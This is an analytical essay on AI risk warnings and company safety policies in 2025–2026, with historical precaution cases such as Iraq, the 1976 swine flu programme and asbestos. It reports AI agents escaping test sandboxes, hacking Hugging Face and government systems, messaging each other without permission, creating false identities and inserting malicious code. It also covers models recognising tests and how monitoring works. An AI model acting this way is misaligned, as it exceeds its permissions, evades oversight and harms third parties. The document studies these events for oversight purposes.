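The best test so far of whether trends can give warning is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release because of its hacking ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

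So it was possible to predict the direction of the step but not its size. There had been other signs. OpenAI had already classed an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking. TechRadar reported that a campaign relying heavily on AI models from 2025 had breached at least nine Mexican government organisations between November 2025 and February 2026.

Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came from training it to write software, especially to keep working on long programming tasks. Someone who followed progress in programming had a better chance of foreseeing it than someone who watched only for training in hacking, who would have missed it.

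People also disagree about the model's general ability. On Anthropic's index, which combines many tests, Mythos Preview scored clearly above the trend from earlier Claude models. Naam compared it with other companies' models and concluded that Anthropic had merely caught up with OpenAI and moved slightly ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepts that the model's larger size accounts for much of the jump, but says that being able to train such a large model usefully was effectively a break in the trend. Outsiders could not have predicted when that advance would come, because only Anthropic knew how close it was.

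A forecaster in early 2026 could reasonably have expected AI to become a serious hacking threat, but probably some months later than it did. The ability kept growing after AISI first measured it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model, including the earlier version, had done before.

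Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports these results. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that three weeks of analysis with the latest models matched a year of manual testing for weaknesses. The company sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its claim is about real software, where Naam would expect AI to disappoint.

### When the tests stop working

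A test can no longer measure progress once models pass nearly all of it. METR reached this point with Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, as The Decoder reports in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Longer tasks take more time to design and to try out on people, and models keep improving in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

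If a model fails a simple version of a dangerous task after a serious effort to get it to succeed, its developer can be fairly confident that it would fail the full version. Once models pass the simple version, the developer needs a harder test to show that they are safe, and may not have one. Companies that promise to treat a model as dangerous unless they can show that it isn't will then have to add safeguards more often, including to some models that do not need them.

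AI models may also behave differently when they detect they are being tested. Pachocki expects them to get better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a safety test and still cause harm in use.

This makes it more important to watch what models do after release, but that is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) examined how well people can oversee AI agents and catch undesirable behaviour. It reported that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated when it warned in May that oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. Todd found that many other forecasts also underestimated the pace of change.

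### How much warning to expect

Testing a finished model before anyone outside the company can use it gives the most dependable warning of misuse by outsiders. The warning time lasts as long as the developer is willing to delay the release and can keep the weights from being stolen.

A model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the harm had begun before a test revealed the problem. To guard against this kind of danger, a developer has to test earlier versions during training and contain them as if they might already be dangerous.

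Trends can give a longer but much rougher warning. In November 2025, AISI's estimate implied that the length of hacking tasks models can complete would double three times in two years. By February, the same calculation gave 14 months for three doublings, and a few weeks later even that looked too long. If the doubling time could be as short as three months and safeguards take six months, work on the safeguards should start when models can complete tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous one.

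Models already do well on written and computer-based biology tests, which is a first warning. Nobody knows how long it will be before novices can use a model's help to succeed in a laboratory. The 2025 trial suggests that they mostly could not at the time. Another trial with current models would show whether that has changed, but it would probably take months, and the 153 people in the 2025 trial were too few to settle the question.

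An ability that nobody has thought to test for may appear without warning. Developers can infer from falling log-perplexity that new abilities are likely, which is a reason to test more widely and release more slowly, but they can't infer from it which safeguards to build.

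## Whether AI companies act when a threshold is near

A warning prevents harm only if the developer acts on it. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had several models that came close to a threshold, or looked dangerous in a way that no threshold covered. Sometimes they added safeguards or held a model back before they knew this was necessary. At other times they rewrote a threshold, or failed to apply a safeguard they had promised. A company can do more than one of these things with the same model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

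### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These are meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under a lighter standard.

In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards, and described applying them as a precaution. But the company had little choice under its policy, which required stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, says the company applied the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The policy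 worked as intended, since it required safeguards while Anthropic was still unsure whether the model needed them.

Anthropic also had its safeguards ready in time. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company started work on them when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that read questions and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill a million megabytes, a thief needs about 17 minutes to copy them at 1,000 megabytes a second, but more than a day at 10 megabytes a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

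Anthropic later described the cost to its business as reasonable. Karnofsky is less sure that this work was the best use of the company's effort. Many teams had to work together to run the classifiers and handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights led the company to neglect more ordinary security.

Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It is therefore unclear whether the precaution was necessary, though it took fairly few resources.

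OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025 when it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence. Anthropic says OpenAI's filters are similar to its own. Both companies could still sell their models to everyone, so caution cost them much less than a delay would have.

The rest of the Opus 4 record is less impressive. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

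Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by an employee. That is a fair point about novices, but the company still relaxed a commitment just before it had to meet it. That month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused it of retreating.

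Anthropic also failed to apply the new safeguards everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed this in an August 2026 risk report. The danger was probably smaller than if the classifiers had been off for the public, because a company can usually identify its contractors. But for eleven months, anyone who relied on Anthropic's announcement would have thought the safeguards covered more than they did.

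### Holding back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* quotes the company's view that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a closed network of partners could use the model, through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic later extended to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Partners that use such a model to repair their own software get a head start on attackers.

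Nothing in Anthropic's policy required this. Six weeks earlier, the company had published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer mentioned hacking as a category of danger. In the previous version, Anthropic had said that AI able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company dropped the category without settling either.

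Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy as a whole. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these reasons explains why Anthropic removed hacking in particular. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought hacking was likely to cause a catastrophe.

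Anthropic's old policy required it to keep assessing hacking ability, but set no threshold and listed no safeguards that crossing one would require. Removing the category therefore did not remove a rule that was about to stop the release of Mythos Preview. It did relieve the company of having to finish the work, just before it announced a model for which a finished rule would have been useful.

The omission of hacking looks stranger now. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats, although he understands the argument that it is not catastrophic enough by itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that hacking has no chapter in the report but accounts for more of the changes than any other subject.

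OpenAI's framework would probably have required safeguards before the release of a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic went further by withholding Mythos Preview from the public.

The restriction was also temporary. On 28 May, seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic said it would widely release models with comparable hacking ability in the coming weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited swift progress on safeguards. The delay cost the company some sales and gave defenders a couple of months, though the US government briefly suspended two Anthropic models in June over concerns about such safeguards.

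Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether Mythos Preview behaved as intended before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A one-day check can't reveal much about what an agent will do in a task that lasts for days.

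### Training pauses after accidents

OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026 by interrupting training itself. Its main reasons, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), were that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

At that level, a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Safeguards are required even during development.

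Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Many other jobs also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

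OpenAI said this had caused great cost and delay, but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is also an if-then commitment, but a model's action triggers it, so nobody has to decide first how capable the model is.

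OpenAI acted early with Astra, tightening its controls while it still only suspected that the model was at the Critical level. But before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The pause was therefore partly a response to the attack, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have happened, or how long it would have lasted, if Astra's test results had been the only reason.

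Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly and left it connected to the internet. Separately, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

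Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 such actions, two of them by an OpenAI model. They included attempts to create false identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

Anthropic was slow to notice the three earlier incidents. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that test, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

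Anthropic now automatically blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

None of Anthropic's written promises required the pause, because in February the company had dropped its general commitment to pause. Karnofsky wrote then that he did not believe this sort of policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly by itself. Two companies paused within six months, but only for weeks and only after accidents, so his prediction has mostly held.

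Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify across the industry, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### How the promises changed

Critics accuse AI companies of moving their thresholds when competition makes them inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks in December 2025 and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons.

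Anthropic does publish such a list, which makes its policy the easiest to check.

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current level. | Reconsider all thresholds whenever it adopts stronger safeguards. | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. |
| May 2025 | Protect weights from insiders, except highly sophisticated ones whom a state has compromised. | Leave out all sophisticated insiders and anyone whom a state has compromised. | Theft by employees adds little to the danger. |
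| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate. | Promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals. | If one company pauses alone, careless rivals may set the pace. |
| February 2026 | Keep assessing hacking ability, with no threshold yet. | No category for hacking. | None |
| May 2026 | Higher biology threshold: the model significantly helps a team make an exceptionally destructive weapon. | The model can replace the scarce experts such a team would need. | The new wording better matches the danger. |

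Competition is the stated reason for only one of these changes, the most important one. That change was less of a reversal than it looked. GovAI notes that the first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has now replaced strict promises that it could relax because of rivals with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

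Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, says that if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of its highest thresholds, its old policy would have forced it to slow down or pause alone, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

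His account is a good argument against promises so demanding that a company will avoid admitting they apply. It is an equally good argument for letting someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, since that would reduce the pressure on the company to deny it without weakening the promise.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research is the clearest case of a company removing a threshold as its models approached it. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to produce a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, its new policy contained only a much higher threshold for AI research, at which AI would double the pace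 of AI progress.

Anthropic dropped the requirement that it make a convincing case for safety at the lower threshold, but it continued to examine the danger. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy requires a report on all the main risks every three to six months.

By August, the company had a more capable model, known only as Model 2, that it used internally and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company admitting it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Withholding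 such a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it but does not reduce the risk that it speeds up AI research inside the company.

OpenAI's record on hacking is more straightforward. The company wrote its current Critical threshold in April 2025, applied it to Astra as written although this caused expensive delays, and only then announced that it would rewrite its framework. Whether the new version is stricter will depend on what it requires of the next model like Astra.

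Mowshowitz says he now takes these documents seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had. That fits the record well, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though the model had no threshold to cross.

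He thinks both companies have made good decisions so far about what to release. But he would like them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

### The biology threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and the other three risks it covered as very low. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which by then had the new wording about replacing scarce experts.

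Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. In August, he had worried that the new wording covered only one route to a weapon.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so a high score is no longer a good measure of how dangerous a model is, and that laboratory studies are too slow to replace those tests.

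The rewritten policy makes the November judgement somewhat easier to believe. Crossing the threshold would have required wider protections but no halt in development, so Anthropic had less to gain from denying a crossing than under the old policy. The drawback is that a crossing would now require much less of the company.

### What outside evaluators can publish

Companies make all these judgements about their own models, but outsiders have begun to check some of them. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on some non-public material from Anthropic, found significant problems in the reasoning of the company's report and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. A reviewer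 with private access was therefore able to publish an unfavourable verdict, though the verdict does not show that the risk was high.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the threshold for AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must protect secrets such as a model's design, size and cost, but they may publish anything else, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

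Access has not steadily widened. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July it changed that promise to at least 200 employees. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation. METR could read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who had the company's permission to share confidential information.

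In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a longer arrangement that would give six METR staff access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

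If an evaluator finds a serious fault two weeks before a release and agrees to delay publishing for a month, the public will learn of it about two weeks after the model is released. Redactions can also hide the evidence behind a verdict, so readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Neither arrangement lets an evaluator stop a release.

Embedded evaluators may be most useful for checking whether a company does what it says it does. Someone with an employee's access can find out, without new testing methods, whether the filters against biological weapons are running on every conversation, including those with contractors.

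## What acting too early and acting too late have cost

When an evaluator reports a growing danger, someone has to choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence. Suppose a threat has probability p of causing 100 units of harm. Acting now costs 1 unit and averts 90% of the harm. Waiting reveals whether the threat is real, but acting then costs the same and averts only 40%.

A government that acts now loses 1 by responding, whether or not the threat is real, and suffers a further harm of 10 if it is. If p is the probability that the threat is real, its expected loss is 1 + 10p. A government that waits loses nothing if the threat isn't real, but loses 1 by responding and suffers a harm of 60 if it is, so its expected loss is 61p. The two are equal when p is 1/51, so acting now is better when p is above about 2%.

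If late action could still avert 80% of the harm, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 21p, even though the harm would be just as large and as likely as before. Acting now would then be better only if p were above 1/11, or about 9%.

A good policy of early action can still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 separate threats each have a 3% chance of being real, and late action averts only 40% of the harm, acting early on all of them costs 130 on average and waiting costs 183. Yet about 97 of the early actions will turn out to have been unnecessary, and anyone who looks at one of those alone will probably call it a waste.

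Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that waiting always reveals whether a threat is real. If waiting gives false reassurance about one real threat in five, the 9% threshold drops to about 4%, because a government that waits will sometimes suffer the whole harm.

Early action may also be expensive. If the measure costs 30 instead of 1, the 9% line rises to 75%, again assuming perfect information. Some measures, such as air strikes and vaccinations, cannot be undone, whereas a regulator can suspend a product and allow it again next year. And a measure may make the danger worse or create a new one.

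Finally, officials usually have to estimate p from evidence that may be wrong, as the American and British governments did before they invaded Iraq.

### Iraq's weapons

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, six months after President Bush published his doctrine of acting against threats before they were fully formed. Both governments said Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, American-led investigators found that he had no such weapons and had not restarted the programmes. A White House commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

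Waiting had produced useful information, but such information helps only if people are prepared to change their minds. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and before the war they reported no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, though they could not account for some of Iraq's old weapons. But Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and American analysts presumed it was doing so again, which led them to dismiss evidence that the weapons did not exist.

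Tony Blair's case for war with Iraq rested partly on a developing threat. In September 2002, he told Parliament that the threat from Iraq's weapons would become a reality at some point. John Chilcot, who led the official British inquiry, said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) that there was no imminent threat in March 2003 and that containment could have continued for some time. British intelligence had judged that Iraq could not develop a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Chilcot accepted that military action might have become necessary later, so he mainly criticized the governments for giving up a good opportunity to wait.

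By July 2009, the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and displaced more than a million people. More than 200 British citizens also died. *Blood and Treasure*, a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates the cost to the American government at $2.89 trillion, including veterans' care until 2050. The figure also covers the later war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and people disagree about how much of that war to blame on the invasion.

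Blair had also received warnings that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda and might put Iraqi weapons in the hands of terrorists. If the weapons had existed, the war could have led to terrorists getting them, which was what he wanted to prevent.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, doctors found a new strain of influenza among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, but no cases turned up in the surrounding towns.

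Health officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished that year's production and would normally slaughter their roosters next. If they did, they could not start again for several months. The government decided to buy enough vaccine for the whole population and budgeted $137 million for it.

The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports more than 450 cases, about one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Some of these people would have developed the syndrome anyway,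 and Sencer and Millar consider it unclear whether the vaccine caused any cases.

Officials had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Because of the roosters, they had to decide soon whether to make the vaccine, but they could have waited to decide whether to inject it. One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to store the vaccine until there was more evidence of an outbreak. That would have let the government make the vaccine in time without exposing millions of people to its side effects.

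But storing the vaccine would have carried a risk too. Officials feared that the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate, and the programme's record supports that fear. At its rate of 45 million people every ten weeks, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken about 48 weeks. The government could have reduced both dangers by vaccinating the people most at risk first and storing the rest of the doses.

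Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control at the time and lost his job after the programme stopped. He and Millar still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the absence of a pandemic doesn't prove them wrong. The programme has to be judged on what officials knew in March 1976 and on whether they should have changed course as the months passed without new cases.

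### A century of warnings about asbestos

Governments had plenty of evidence that asbestos was dangerous and acted on it slowly. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs. In 1930, a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers it examined, and Britain introduced dust controls the following year. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal, in 1960. Britain did not ban all types of asbestos until 1999.

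Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone inhales asbestos fibres. This delay made it easy to underestimate the danger, because the people falling ill in 1960 had worked in the dustier factories of the 1920s and 1930s. Manufacturers could say they had since solved the problem, and nobody could fully check this until the next generation of workers grew old. More than 2,000 people a year have continued to die of mesothelioma in Britain long after the country banned asbestos.

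The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when its link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs. Such an estimate depends on what people would have used instead, since asbestos also protected buildings and ships from fire. But governments could have required much stricter dust controls without waiting for a perfect substitute.

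### Britain's plans for the wrong pandemic

Britain planned early for an influenza pandemic but not for COVID-19, so it responded late to COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues note that an official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios. They report that the government's main security risk assessment still leaves out many developing threats because it excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

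The government was also slow to act once the disease arrived. In 2025, the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic reported a modelling estimate that starting the lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000. If infections double every three and a half days, a lockdown that starts a week later has to control an outbreak four times as large.

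The 23,000 figure is uncertain because many people had already begun to stay at home, and models give different estimates of how much difference a legal order made. Lockdowns also do great damage themselves, but the inquiry thought Britain might have avoided one altogether by introducing milder measures sooner. Acting late may therefore have made the response more harmful as well as less effective.

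### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these four cases because they went badly, so the cases can't show whether governments act too early more often than too late. A warning that officials ignored becomes famous if a disaster follows, but hardly anybody studies the ignored warnings that came to nothing. People also soon forget minor overreactions, such as an unnecessary week of extra inspections, whereas an unnecessary war leads to a public inquiry.

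The benefit of successful prevention is hard to measure. If engineers repair a dam in time, there is no flood damage to compare with the cost of the repair. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. This could mean that the repairs worked or that many of them were unnecessary, and each explanation is probably true of some systems.

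In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* report (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation of health or environmental risks. They judged that only four were clear false alarms, one of which was the swine flu programme. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question.

This suggests that critics of precaution exaggerate how often it fails in this field. But the agency supports the precautionary principle, and the count depends on how Hansen and Tickner classified the unsettled cases. We can also learn little from the count about war, where secrecy makes evidence harder to check and a mistake does far more harm than a needless safety rule.

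### The staged release of GPT-2

An early precaution in AI did comparatively little harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

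When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and the worst fears about it proved unfounded. But the precaution did little harm, mainly delaying researchers who wanted the full model by nine months. OpenAI could end the delay at any time, whereas publishing the weights on the first day would have been irreversible.

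Holding back a model gives others time to prepare only until somebody else builds an equivalent. In August 2019, two young researchers released their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

### The escaped agents of 2026

*An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) points out that researchers had long warned that AI agents would one day carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with its usual safeguards reduced.

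The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

OpenAI had received several warnings. Its own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the Axios report give this sequence:

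- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Security staff repaired it and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' messages.
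- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the attack and announced it on 16 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. With hindsight, stopping the test in June would clearly have been less disruptive. It would have delayed one evaluation, whereas the late response contributed to that summer's pause in training.

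The staff on call did not have that hindsight, and they may see many alarms that lead to nothing. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* cites a report that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models. Stopping work for a week after every alarm would be very expensive. A short pause would cost much less, which is an argument for OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

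OpenAI later ran records of the attack through its improved monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test was easier than a real one, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying the attack. A new escape in September is better evidence. The monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

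### Other breaches came to light later

Other companies had missed similar incidents. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Claude attacked real systems in a handful of tests and in one case stole a database of a company's internal data. The breaches went back to April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said that Anthropic found the attacks because it had started looking, and that nobody knew how common such attacks were.

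Meta and Google then disclosed breaches by their own models. Google said its models had stopped once they recognised the targets were real, according to Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*.

In June, an OpenAI agent had also entered Australia's public health insurance system through a statistics website and gained access to non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it two weeks later and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Ghoshal, 2026, *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*).

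By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also sent warnings when an agent might have disrupted a website, so not every warning means a break-in. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* says that agents from four companies breached hundreds of systems, but gives no source for the number.

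### How the incidents changed politics

Before July, a sceptic could say there was almost no public example of an AI agent breaking into a real company by itself. Then the attack on Hugging Face became one of Amodei's main reasons for asking the industry to slow down. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. The Australian Senate called on Altman and Amodei to testify. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who had argued for rules that produce better evidence, told the Harvard Gazette that the incidents had done a lot to provoke a reckoning among the public and policymakers.

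The breaches did not produce agreement on what to do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested that the problem might be "as simple as engineering", and Trump continued to dismiss the larger risks. Huang has a point about these breaches, since better isolation and monitoring could have prevented many of them. But OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, and the agents got past it by finding flaws nobody knew about.

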